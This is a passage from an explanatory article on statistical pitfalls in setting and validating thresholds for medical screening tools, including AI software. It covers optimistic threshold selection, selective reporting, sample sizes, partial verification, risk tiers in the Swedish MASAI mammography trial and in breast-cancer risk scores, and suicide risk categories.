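The error in sensitivity in any one sample is not all due to chance, since a sample that leads to a threshold of 5 really would find more cases than a threshold of 8. Adding the errors in sensitivity and specificity avoids this problem. In samples of 100 people, sensitivity and specificity added up to an average of 7.0 points more than their true sum at a threshold of 8. No threshold has a higher true sum than 8, so the samples overstated the sum at their chosen thresholds by at least 7.0 points on average. With samples of 1,000, they overstated it by at least 1.2 points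 on average.

The threshold of 8 applies only to this experiment, because the researchers combined studies that used different kinds of diagnostic interview. For clinical use, they refer readers to their full meta-analysis, which supports the standard threshold of 10 when the benchmark is an interview by a trained clinician.

Bhandari, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools*, had already found much the same with the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire for women who are pregnant or have recently given birth. In their full population of 13,255 women, the best threshold was 11. In samples of 100, the chosen thresholds ranged from 5 to 17, and sensitivity came out 6.5 percentage points too high on average. In samples of 1,000, the range was 8 to 13 and the error was 1.4 points. The chosen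 threshold was 11 in 30% of the smaller samples and 71% of the larger ones.

Researchers often mistake this scatter for a real difference between populations. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires. The studies had a median of 194 participants and only about 20 cases. In 76% of them, the best threshold differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those the researchers recommended the new threshold for their population. Bhandari and colleagues looked at 14 recent studies of the Edinburgh scale, and none attributed an unusual threshold to a small sample.

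Samples of 200 women from a single population led to thresholds from 6 to 16 on the Edinburgh scale. Validating the scale in each local setting may well be worthwhile, but a similar spread of thresholds between studies is weak evidence for doing so. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy*, which covers screening tools for adolescents in sub-Saharan Africa, combined studies that used thresholds from 9 to 16 and treats that spread as a reason for local validation.

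### Machine-learning scores

These experiments used questionnaires, but the researchers could have done the same with the output of a neural network, because they needed only each person's score and diagnosis. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) make the same point about validation studies in general in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*. Their methods apply equally to regression, machine learning and other AI, because validating a model does not involve examining how it calculates risks.

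The problem could be worse with machine learning. The PHQ-9 has only 27 useful thresholds, while a score with many decimal places can have one between any two people, which gives more chances to find one that looks accurate by luck. Developers who choose a threshold on their training data also face overfitting. The model has partly fitted the quirks of those people, so it separates them better than it will separate anyone else, and every threshold looks more accurate than it is.

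Machine-learning studies are often larger than questionnaire studies, which helps, but the precision of a sensitivity estimate depends mostly on the number of cases. A sample of 1,000 people from a population with 1% prevalence has about 10 cases, as few as a depression study of 100 people with 10% prevalence.

Choosing a threshold to reach a target sensitivity leads to a similar error. Suppose a developer has 20 cases and sets the threshold at the 18th-highest score, so that the tool finds 18 of them, or 90%. The 20 scores divide the scale into 21 gaps, and a new case's score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Since 18 of the gaps are above the threshold, the tool should find 18/21 of new cases on average, or 86%. There is also about a one in five chance that its true sensitivity is below 80%. To find 90% of new cases on average, the developer should choose a threshold that finds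 19 of the 20. The error is smaller with more cases. If the developer has 100 cases and the threshold finds 90 of them, the expected sensitivity is 90/101, or 89%.

### Publishing only the thresholds that did well

Combining many small studies in a meta-analysis should average out chance variation, but not if researchers publish results only for the thresholds that did well. In *Selective Cutoff Reporting in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2017) obtained the original data from 13 of the 16 studies in an earlier meta-analysis of the PHQ-9. They compared the combined sensitivity from the published results with the combined sensitivity from all the data. Eleven of the 13 studies had published results for the standard threshold of 10, but no other threshold had published results from more than six.

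| Threshold | Sensitivity, published results | Sensitivity, all data |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 85% | 97% |
| 8 | 79% | 93% |
| 9 | 78% | 89% |
| 10 | 85% | 87% |
| 11 | 92% | 83% |
| 12 | 82% | 77% |
| 13 | 82% | 67% |
| 14 | 71% | 59% |

In the published results, sensitivity rises from 78% at a threshold of 9 to 92% at 11 because different studies contributed results for different thresholds. Within a single group of people, sensitivity cannot rise with the threshold, since a higher threshold never flags more of them. Researchers tended to publish results for lower thresholds when the questionnaire had missed many cases at 10, and for higher thresholds when it had found nearly all of them. The results for 11 therefore come mainly from studies in which the questionnaire did unusually well.

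Specificity differed by no more than 1 point at any threshold. Even so, a reader relying on the published results would choose the wrong threshold, because the Youden index is highest at 11 in the published results and at 10 in the full data. In *Selective cutoff reporting in studies of the accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* (2021), Neupane, Levis and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 studies and 11,773 people. Published results understated sensitivity by a median of 6 points at thresholds below 10 and overstated it by 7 points at thresholds above 10.

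Some meta-analyses combine each study's own best threshold, which makes the result even harder to use. *Validity of the Spanish-Language Patient Health Questionnaires 2 and 9* combined nine studies of the PHQ-9, only one of which had set its threshold in advance. The best thresholds in the other eight ranged from 5 to 12. The overall sensitivity was 86% and the specificity 80%, but those figures don't correspond to any single threshold a clinic could use. Specificity was lower in the studies with thresholds of 10 or more (75%) than in those with lower thresholds (82%), although raising a threshold should increase specificity. With so few studies, this could be chance, or the two groups of studies may have covered quite different patients.

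Researchers can avoid selective reporting by publishing the four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) at every threshold, or by sharing the data. If they have done neither, a meta-analyst can ask for the original data or use a statistical model to estimate the missing results. Some of these models assume that results are missing at random, which is untrue when reporting is selective.

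### Choosing the threshold first and testing it afterwards

To get a reliable estimate of accuracy, developers need to choose the threshold on one group of people and test it on another. They fit the model on training data and choose the threshold on the same data or, better, on a separate tuning set. They then record the threshold, lock the software, and run it once on people whose data were not used in the earlier steps. Each person's records should be in only one of the sets, because two X-rays of the same chest are too alike to count as independent.

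The trial of IDx-DR, the system for detecting eye damage from diabetes, followed this procedure. The study of the diabetes model that referred nine in ten people also followed it in its own way, so the sensitivity it reported is a fair estimate, even though the tool is poor.

If the test goes badly, the developers may be tempted to move the threshold and recalculate the results on the same people. If they do, they have used those people's data for tuning and need to test the new threshold on a new group.

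Without a dated, public record of the threshold, readers can't easily check a claim that researchers chose it in advance. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues describe a review of D-dimer, a blood test for clots. In 76 analyses that used one type of the test, researchers reported setting the threshold beforehand, but the thresholds ranged from 40 to 1,000 nanograms per millilitre, which makes it hard to believe that all of them were planned.

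When a study is too small to divide, researchers can use bootstrapping to correct for optimism. They draw a random sample from their own data with replacement, choose the best threshold in that sample, and compare its accuracy there with its accuracy in the original data. After repeating this several hundred times, they subtract the average difference, which estimates the optimism, from the accuracy they first measured. Both resampling studies suggest this method, but Bhandari and colleagues add that nobody had yet tested it for mental health screening. Bootstrapping also can't show how the tool would perform in a different clinic. To find that out, researchers can test the tool on new people from that clinic.

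### Intervals and sample size

Testing on new people removes the optimism, but chance still affects the result. A tool that finds 18 of 20 cases has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but its true sensitivity could easily be much lower. Researchers usually express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

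The simplest method takes the measured proportion and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For 18 of 20, this gives a range of 77% to 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson method works better with small numbers. If the tool finds a proportion *p* of *n* cases and *z* is 1.96, the interval is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a tool detects 18 of 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 70% to 97%. A screening programme with 100 cases could then miss between 3 and 30 of them. The table shows how the interval narrows as the number of cases grows.

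| Cases found | 95% interval for sensitivity | People to test if prevalence is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% | 2,000 |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | 5,000 |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | 10,000 |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% | 20,000 |
| 450 of 500 | 87% to 92% | 50,000 |

Researchers can also start from the width they want and work out how many people they need. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2024), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give formulas for this. If π is the prevalence and *W* the width of the 95% interval, the number of people needed to estimate sensitivity is

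$$N=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times(1-\text{sensitivity})}{\pi\times(W/3.92)^2}$$

and the number needed to estimate specificity is

$$N=\frac{\text{specificity}\times(1-\text{specificity})}{(1-\pi)\times(W/3.92)^2}$$

The 3.92 is twice 1.96 because the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Whittle and colleagues suggest an interval width of 0.1 or less, or at most 10 percentage points from end to end.

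In the invented programme, the prevalence is 1%, and the expected sensitivity and specificity at threshold A are 90% and 80%. For a width of 0.1, (*W*/3.92)² is 0.00065. The sensitivity formula gives 0.09 / (0.01 × 0.00065), or about 13,830 people, of whom 138 would have the disease. The specificity formula gives 0.16 / (0.99 × 0.00065), or about 250 people. A study of 1,000 people could estimate specificity precisely but would estimate sensitivity very imprecisely. Halving the width would take four times as many people.

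The formulas use the same approximation as the simple interval, so they can give too small a sample size when the expected sensitivity is close to 100%. Whittle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will get worse. In their example, 43% of patients do. At a threshold of 10%, where the model's expected sensitivity is about 99%, the formula gives a sample size of only 42 patients, or about 18 cases. If the model found all 18, the Wilson interval would run from 82% to 100%, which is nearly twice the intended width.

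This does no harm in their example, because they advise researchers to also calculate the sample size for calibration and use the largest result. Calibration required 949 patients there, and they expect it to require more than the threshold measures in most cases. But calibration does not apply if a tool's scores are not meant as probabilities, and in a screening population the study's size will then usually depend on how many patients are needed to estimate sensitivity.

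To choose a sample size, researchers also have to guess the sensitivity before measuring it. Zapf and Hoyer, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020* (2021), mention a study whose researchers expected a sensitivity of 91% and found 75.8%. A study needs 126 cases to get a confidence interval 10 points wide if the sensitivity is 91%, but 282 if it is 75.8%. Zapf and Hoyer propose recalculating the sample size partway through the study. Sadatsafavi and colleagues instead propose treating the expected accuracy as uncertain from the start and choosing a sample large enough to give, for example, a 90% chance of reaching the intended width.

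### When only flagged people get the confirming test

All these calculations assume that researchers know who has the disease. But programmes often give the confirming test only to people the tool has flagged, which is called partial verification. They then find none of the cases the tool missed, and if they assume that everyone the tool did not flag is healthy, its sensitivity appears to be 100%.

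The next table shows this for the invented programme at threshold A, where the tool flags 2,070 of 10,000 people. In the last two columns, the programme also tests 793 of the 7,930 unflagged people, chosen at random. This sample includes one of the 10 missed cases, as expected when testing one person in ten.

| | Everyone tested | Only flagged people tested, the rest assumed healthy | One in ten unflagged people also tested, raw counts | One in ten unflagged people also tested, weighted |
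|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Missed cases counted | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| False referrals | 1,980 | 1,980 | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| Healthy unflagged people counted | 7,920 | 7,930 | 792 | 7,920 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 100% | 98.9% | 90% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% | 28.6% | 80% |

If a study tests only one in ten unflagged people, the analyst has to count each person in that sample ten times, as in the last column. Using the raw counts makes the estimates of sensitivity much too high and specificity much too low.

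*Accuracy of the Whooley questions and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* reports results from early pregnancy. Of the 147 women whom interviewers found to have depression, 98 had scored above the threshold, an unweighted sensitivity of 67%. Weighting lowered the estimate to 59%.

Weighting makes the estimate correct on average, but any single estimate can still depend on a few people. In the invented programme, there is a 35% chance that the sample of 793 would include none of the 10 missed cases, in which case the estimated sensitivity would again be 100%. If the sample included three, the estimate would be 75%. Missed cases are more common just below the threshold than far below it, so a programme can get a steadier estimate by testing a larger share of the people just below it and giving each of them a smaller weight.

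When the confirming test is too invasive for people who seem healthy, researchers can wait and see who develops symptoms. For example, the Dutch breast screening study counted cancers that surfaced between screening rounds. This approach misses cancers that never cause symptoms and may include some that began after the screening test, so the result depends on how long the researchers wait.

### Reference standards and unrepresentative samples

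The confirming test, or reference standard, can also be wrong. When a disease is rare, even a low false positive rate on that test can badly distort an estimate of sensitivity. Suppose the reference standard in the invented programme finds all 100 cases but also wrongly diagnoses 1% of the 9,900 healthy people, or 99 of them. If the tool flags these 99 people at the same rate as other healthy people, it flags about 20 of them. Its measured sensitivity is then 110 out of 199, or 55%, although its true sensitivity is 90%.

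The error can also make the software's sensitivity look too high. If the reference standard is a radiologist reading the same X-ray as the software, both may miss the same faint signs of disease, and those cases are then not counted as misses.

The choice of reference standard can change which threshold looks best. In the full PHQ-9 meta-analysis that Levis and colleagues describe, the best threshold was 10 in studies that used semistructured interviews, the gold standard, and 8 in studies that used fully structured interviews, which people without clinical training can carry out.

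Because cases are rare, many researchers recruit people with the disease and people without it separately, in what is called a case-control design. This gives a precise estimate of sensitivity at low cost, but the estimate will be too high if the cases come from a hospital, where disease is usually more advanced. Suppose a tool finds 95% of advanced cases and 70% of early ones. Its sensitivity is 92.5% in a hospital sample where 90% of cases are advanced, but 77.5% in a screening programme where 30% are. The estimate of specificity will also be too high if the comparison group consists of young, healthy volunteers. A tool that reads chest X-rays, for instance, is much more likely to raise false alarms in people with other lung diseases.

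The South African X-ray study also fixed the proportion of people with tuberculosis, but it drew everyone from the same survey of the general population, which avoids much of this bias.

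## Grouping scores into risk tiers

A screening programme with more than two options for follow-up needs more than one threshold. It might recall some people at the next routine round, give others a cheap second test and refer the rest immediately. Two thresholds divide people into three risk tiers, and everyone in a tier gets the same follow-up.

In a new hypothetical example, a tool scores 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and uses two thresholds to sort them into low, medium and high risk tiers.

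| Tier | People | Cases | People without the disease | Risk in the tier | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7,000 | 10 | 6,990 | 0.14% | 0.14 |
| Medium | 2,500 | 30 | 2,470 | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| High | 500 | 60 | 440 | 12% | 13.5 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | |

If referral is the only action available, the programme has to pick one of the two thresholds. Referring the medium and high tiers gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 71%. Referring only the high tier lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to 96%. The medium tier contains 82 healthy people for each case, compared with about seven in the high tier.

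A tier has a likelihood ratio, just as a single score does. The high tier contains 60% of the ill people and 4.4% of the healthy ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 13.5. A high result raises a person's odds of being ill from 1:99 to about 1:7, a risk of 12%. A low result reduces the risk from 1% to 0.14%, or one in 700.

A medium result raises a person's risk only slightly, from 1% before the test to 1.2%, though the label "medium" sounds like a mild warning.

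### A reason for each boundary

A boundary between tiers is useful only if the programme does something different on each side of it. The single-threshold formula then applies to each boundary separately, where *H* is the extra harm the stronger action does to a healthy person and *B* is the extra benefit it brings to an ill one.

Suppose the programme in the example has these three options (all values invented):

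| Action | Harm to a healthy person | Benefit to an ill person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the next round | 0 | 0 |
| Second blood test | 0.1 | 30 |
| Immediate referral | 1 | 50 |

The blood test has less benefit than referral because it misses some cases and delays diagnosis in others. Moving a person from no action to the blood test adds 0.1 units of harm if they don't have the condition or 30 units of benefit if they do, so the lower boundary should be at a risk of 0.1/30.1, or 0.33%. Moving them from the blood test to immediate referral adds 0.9 units of harm or 20 of benefit, so the upper boundary should be at 0.9/20.9, or 4.3%.

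The average risks in the three tiers (0.14%, 1.2% and 12%) fit these boundaries. Referring the high tier is worth 2,560 units, and giving the medium tier a blood test adds 653. Referring the medium tier instead would cause a net harm of 970 units. A medium result barely changes the estimate of a person's risk, but the tier is still worth having because the programme has a low-burden test that suits people at average risk.

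With a worse blood test, the tier would have no purpose. If the test did 0.5 units of harm and brought only 10 units of benefit, the lower boundary would be 4.8% and the upper one 1.2%. Because the lower boundary would be above the upper one, the blood test would not be the best choice at any level of risk, and the programme should go back to a single referral threshold of about 2%.

Wynants and colleagues complain that researchers often divide patients into risk groups without a clinical or theoretical basis. Splitting people into thirds or tenths, for example, sets the size of each tier but gives no reason to treat the tiers differently.

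### The Swedish mammography trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need two readers and leave the rest to one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

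The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10.

| Score | Tier | Radiologists | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Low | One | |
| 8 to 9 | Intermediate | One | The software marked suspicious findings on the image |
| 10 | High | Two | The software marked suspicious findings on the image |
| Top 1% of scores | Extra-high | Two | As for 10, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive |

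Each boundary in this scheme changes how mammograms are read. The marks appear at a score of 8, a second radiologist joins at 10, and the radiologists' instructions change for the top 1%. The manufacturer had set the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score, but in the trial only 7.2% scored 10. The software failed to score 0.7% of mammograms, and two radiologists read these.

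The final results came out in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues. The last three rows of this table come from that paper, and the other rows come from the earlier one.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
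| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and false positives hardly changed. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not found at screening but detected before the next round or within two years. The researchers decided in advance that the AI procedure would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than with double reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure passed narrowly. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The trial is therefore good evidence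 that the procedure is not much worse than double reading, but weak evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, even though it looks more impressive. The rates imply 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Adding the cancers found at screening brings the totals to 420 and 355. Because women were randomly assigned, the two groups should have contained about the same number with cancer. The 65 extra cancers in the AI group all raise its measured sensitivity, but some may be due to chance. Others would probably have gone unnoticed for more than two years in the control group, and some of those may never have caused harm.

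The evidence from cancer types is mixed. The AI group had 53 more invasive cancers than the control group, and 33 of these were grade I, which tend to grow slowly. It also had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue, but no increase in the low-grade kind that adds most clearly to overdiagnosis. The AI group had fewer interval cancers larger than 20 mm (38, compared with 48).

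The trial can't isolate the effect of the tiers, because the software also marked findings and showed radiologists its scores. Hernström and colleagues meant the scores to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists more cautious about recalling women with low scores and more alert to cancer in women with high ones. Removing a second reader can't by itself increase cancer detection, so the increase almost certainly came from the marks and scores, while the tiers reduced the reading workload.

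Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study that fits this explanation. In that study, AI supported double reading without reducing the number of readers, and detection on ordinary mammograms was 8.1 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in a matched group from earlier screening. A trial could separate the two effects by adding a third group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the help of AI marks.

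Some researchers want no human to read the examinations in the low tier. *AI performance by mammographic density* estimated the effect of this using 99,489 past examinations in Norway, in which screening had found 688 cancers.

| Score | Examinations | Cancers found at screening | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 55,150 | 15 | 3,677 |
| 6 to 7 | 15,297 | 6 | 2,550 |
| 8 to 10 | 29,042 | 667 | 44 |

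According to *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, radiologists would read 71% fewer examinations and miss 3.1% of the cancers if they did not read examinations with scores of 1 to 7. Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describes a similar Norwegian estimate for three-dimensional mammograms, in which radiologists would read about 70% less and miss 2.7% of cancers.

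MASAI offers little support for leaving the low tier without a radiologist. It used the same boundary, between scores of 7 and 8, but reduced the number of radiologists reading each low-tier mammogram from two to one, not to none. A programme that removed the last reader would have to weigh avoiding a few thousand readings against missing one cancer. The Norwegian figures also count only cancers that radiologists found at screening, so they don't show how many more were present in the low tier.

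### What tiers lose and what they gain

Grouping scores discards information. In the invented example, the AUC is 0.87 when the tool reports three tiers. It falls to 0.80 if the tool merges medium with high, and to 0.78 if it merges medium with low. The original scores would probably have an AUC above 0.87, since they also rank people within each tier.

Wynants and colleagues object that a tier treats everyone in it as having the same risk, while people with nearly equal risks can fall into different tiers. With the invented costs, a person with a 4.2% risk gets a blood test and a person with a 4.4% risk gets an immediate referral.

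Any rule for choosing between two actions has to switch from one to the other somewhere. The switch at a tier boundary does little harm if the boundary is in the right place, because the two actions are then about equally good for people near it. The change in label is harder to justify, because someone who moves from "medium" to "high" may think their risk has risen a great deal when it has risen by a fraction of a percentage point.

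The lost information matters most when patients can use it themselves. If the threshold for classing an ovarian tumour as high-risk is 41%, a woman with a 30% risk of cancer counts as low-risk, but many women would want to know the actual figure before deciding on surgery. Wynants and colleagues also give the example of couples having trouble conceiving, who may find an estimate of their chance of pregnancy very useful even if the model is only moderately good at distinguishing those who will conceive from those who won't.

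Tiers have practical advantages too. Staff in an emergency department have no time to discuss what a risk of 7% means, and Wynants and colleagues accept that groups tied to a recommended action make decisions easier there. Tiers also make care more consistent. Without a fixed rule, the sixteen radiologists in MASAI might have disagreed about which mammograms needed a second opinion. And most services offer only a few pathways, such as one or two readers for a mammogram, so each score has to be matched to one of them.

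These advantages come from the action assigned to each tier, so a programme can use the tier to decide what happens next and still tell the patient their predicted risk, provided the tool is calibrated.

### A five-year risk test for breast cancer

Tiers can be applied to tools that produce a percentage, such as Allix5, sold as Clairity Breast, which estimates from a mammogram a woman's chance of getting breast cancer within five years. The FDA authorised it in May 2025 and specified in the authorisation order that the software is not intended to detect cancer or recommend care (FDA, 2025). It was the first tool of its type, and others have followed. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography News* that one of them, Mammo Risk, which also works with three-dimensional mammograms, got clearance in November 2026.

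The tiers come from guidelines by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. A risk below 1.7% counts as average, 1.7% to 3.0% as intermediate and anything higher as high. *AI Tops Density in Predicting Breast Cancer Risk* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study that applied these tiers to about 245,000 mammograms. Over five years, 5.9% of women in the high tier got breast cancer, compared with 1.3% in the average tier. Breast density, which doctors in many American states must tell women about, was a much weaker predictor, with cancer in 3.2% of women with dense breasts and 2.7% of others.

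We can also estimate the middle tier from the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *Allix5* (2025) reproduces. The main study divided 77,511 mammograms from five American sites into ten equal groups by predicted risk and compared the predictions with actual outcomes. The next table is a rough calculation from those groups. It leaves out cancers that were already present and were diagnosed soon after the mammogram.

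| Tier | Share of mammograms | Five-year risk | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (below 1.7%) | about 35% | 1.1% | 0.4 |
| Intermediate (1.7% to 3.0%) | about 31% | 2.3% | 0.9 |
| High (above 3.0%) | about 34% | 4.4% | 1.7 |

Being in the middle tier again barely changes a woman's risk from the study average of 2.6%. The high tier is much less informative than in the invented example, where its likelihood ratio was 13.5. This is expected because predicting a cancer years ahead is harder than finding one that is already there. The AUC was 0.70 for all the mammograms and 0.66 after excluding cancers already present.

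The lowest tier's name, "average", is misleading, because a woman with exactly the average risk in this study, 2.6%, is well above the tier's limit and counts as intermediate. This matters more now that NCCN has changed its screening guidelines. AuntMinnie's *NCCN updates breast cancer screening guidelines* reports that the 2026 version treats an AI-based five-year risk of 1.7% or more as a sign of increased risk, and links it to extra imaging and ways of reducing risk. About two-thirds of the mammograms in the FDA study would meet that criterion.

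It is less clear what should change at 3%. *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes the physician Kenny Lin, who lists the same possible next steps for the intermediate and high tiers, more intensive screening or risk-reducing drugs. If the steps are the same, the boundary at 3% changes only the label. If doctors reserved the drugs for women above 3%, the boundary would affect treatment. By the formula, it would then be right if the benefit of treating a woman who would otherwise get cancer were about 32 times the harm of treating one who would not. The size of that benefit is doubtful because, as Lin points out, trials of these drugs found fewer diagnoses of breast cancer but no fewer deaths from it.

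The same test also shows an advantage of tiers. In the tenth of mammograms with the highest predictions, the average predicted risk was 8.7% and the observed risk was 5.7%, again excluding cancers already present. The FDA accepted this error, with a warning on scores above 5%, because guidelines recommend action at much lower risks. A woman who gets a score of 8.7% instead of 5.7% is in the high tier either way, so her tier is accurate even though her score is too high.

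Near a boundary, small errors can change a patient's tier. The manufacturer took mammograms from 102 patients and altered each to imitate the differences between repeat examinations. On average, the standard deviation of a patient's scores was 17.5% of their mean. If errors follow a bell curve, a woman whose score averages 1.9% would get a result below 1.7% about one time in four. That small change would move her from "intermediate" to "average", and she might no longer qualify for extra imaging.

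### How people respond to labels

The FDA's order lists the ways people could misread a result from such a test. A doctor could put a patient in the wrong category, or a patient could take "low risk" to mean negligible risk and skip the ordinary screening she still needs. Debra Monticciolo of the American College of Radiology raised the second concern in remarks to the *New York Times* that Schwitzer reproduces.

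The worry is more pressing now that a company sells the test directly to women for $249, without a doctor's order. Schwitzer also quotes readers' comments on the newspaper's article, including one from a woman who wrote that her score had added anxiety when she would otherwise have felt good about a clear mammogram. Such comments show that some people react this way, but not how many. Finding out whether a percentage alone would have worried her less than a label would take an experiment that gave similar women one or the other.

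The MASAI trial offers better evidence on how radiologists respond to risk tiers. The software put 655 mammograms in the extra-high tier. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9%. Hernström and colleagues attribute the low number of false positives to the radiologists' freedom to overrule the software.

Unlike the radiologists, a woman reading her result at home cannot check the label against the image. She also cannot tell from the label how large the risk is. It would help to add the risk as a count of people, for example that about 1 in 90 women in the "average" tier get breast cancer within five years, so she can see that the risk is small but not zero.

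### Suicide risk categories

Official guidance in England rejects risk tiers for suicide and self-harm. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells staff not to use risk tools, or an overall grading into low, medium and high, to predict suicide or further self-harm. Staff also must not use them to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. The *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) asks training bodies to pass these rules on. Its stated reason is that the tools are nearly always wrong, because fewer than one in 20 of the people they flag go on to die by suicide.

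The tools are wrong about more than 95% of the people they flag, but they flag far fewer people than they assess. A tool with a low positive predictive value can still be acceptable. WHO accepts 5% in tuberculosis screening, where the people flagged get a harmless sputum test.

A stronger argument concerns the people outside the high tier. Suppose 10,000 people come to hospital after harming themselves, and 50 of them later die by suicide. Suppose a tool separates these 50 from the others as well as the invented tool at the start of this section separates the ill from the healthy. Its high tier would contain 472 people, of whom 30 (6.4%) would die by suicide. The other 20 deaths would be among people in the medium and low tiers. If the hospital sent people in those tiers home without further help, it would turn away two in five of the people who most needed it.

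The same calculation applies to a machine-learning model, because the outcome is just as rare whatever method predicts it. A high tier in which half of the people die would need a likelihood ratio of 199, about 15 times that of the invented tool. A model could have a high AUC and still fall far short of that ratio.

The rule that each boundary needs its own action also counts against these tiers. In cancer screening, most people don't have the disease and gain nothing from a referral, so it makes sense to look for a score below which a referral does more harm than good. People who have harmed themselves are already in distress, and a careful assessment can help them whether or not they would otherwise have died, so no score is low enough to justify withholding it. The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* explains that, under the guideline, staff should concentrate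 on each person's needs and on how to support their safety immediately and in the long term.

Some researchers have criticised the evidence review behind NICE's rule, but health services are putting the rule into practice. In April 2025, NHS England issued guidance that also rules out scores and tiers for such decisions. CHFT's *Self harm and suicide screening changes in EPR*, a notice to staff at a hospital trust in northern England, describes how the trust changed the screening form in its electronic records as a result. Staff still make an initial risk assessment, but they use it to plan how to keep the patient safe while treating the injury.

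NICE's position seems right for any tool that would reduce someone's care. The case against a tool is weaker if it only adds help, such as an earlier follow-up call for people with high scores, as long as everyone else still gets a full assessment.

### Indeterminate results

Some tools return "indeterminate" or "uncertain" when a person's score falls between two thresholds, or when they can't produce a score, for instance because a photograph is too blurred.

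Results between two thresholds form a medium tier, and "indeterminate" is often a more accurate name for it. In the invented example, "indeterminate" describes a likelihood ratio of 1.2 better than "medium" does. But when results are called indeterminate, researchers may be tempted to leave those people out when they calculate accuracy. The table shows how much leaving out the medium tier changes the measured accuracy of the tool in the example.

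| How the study counts the indeterminate results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 86% | 94% |
| Counts them as positive | 90% | 71% |
| Counts them as negative | 60% | 96% |
| Counts them all as errors | 60% | 71% |

The first row looks far better than the others because it leaves out the people to whom the tool gave no answer, who make up 25% of everyone screened and 30% of those with the disease. No programme could achieve those figures for everyone it screens, because it must also decide whether to refer these people. If it refers them all, it gets the results in the second row, and if it refers none of them, it gets those in the third.

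When accuracy is calculated without indeterminate results, a developer can usually raise it by widening the indeterminate zone. The tool then classifies only people with very high or very low scores, and it is seldom wrong about them. An accuracy figure for such a tool therefore means little without the share of people, both with and without the disease, who got an indeterminate result.

In December 2026, researchers presented a mammography tool that sorts its predictions into a rule-in zone, a rule-out zone and an uncertain zone, where radiologists should rely on their own judgement. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 93% or 95% (the article gives both figures), compared with 73.3% for standard AI and 61.7% for radiologists without AI. Hall doesn't give the share of mammograms in the uncertain zone or explain how the researchers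 counted them, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

Another reason for caution is that the study must have included a much higher proportion of cancers than a screening programme would see, so women in ordinary screening could fall into the three zones in quite different proportions. Radiologists without AI had a negative predictive value of 66.4%, meaning that about one in three women they cleared had cancer, compared with about one in 560 in the control group of the Swedish trial.

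The share of patients a tool can't score depends heavily on where it is used. IDx-DR, which checks for eye damage from diabetes, gave no result for 37% of patients in the German hospital, far more than in its American trial. If the hospital referred all of them to an eye specialist, it would be sending more than a third of its patients, in addition to those who tested positive. If it referred none of them, any eye damage they had would go unnoticed, and the system's published sensitivity would not include those missed cases.

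## Moving a threshold to a new site, population or software version

Programmes often take their threshold from the manufacturer, a published study or another clinic. Whoever chose it used data from different people, often collected on different equipment and sometimes analysed with an older version of the software. Each of these differences can change how many cases the programme misses and how many healthy people it refers.

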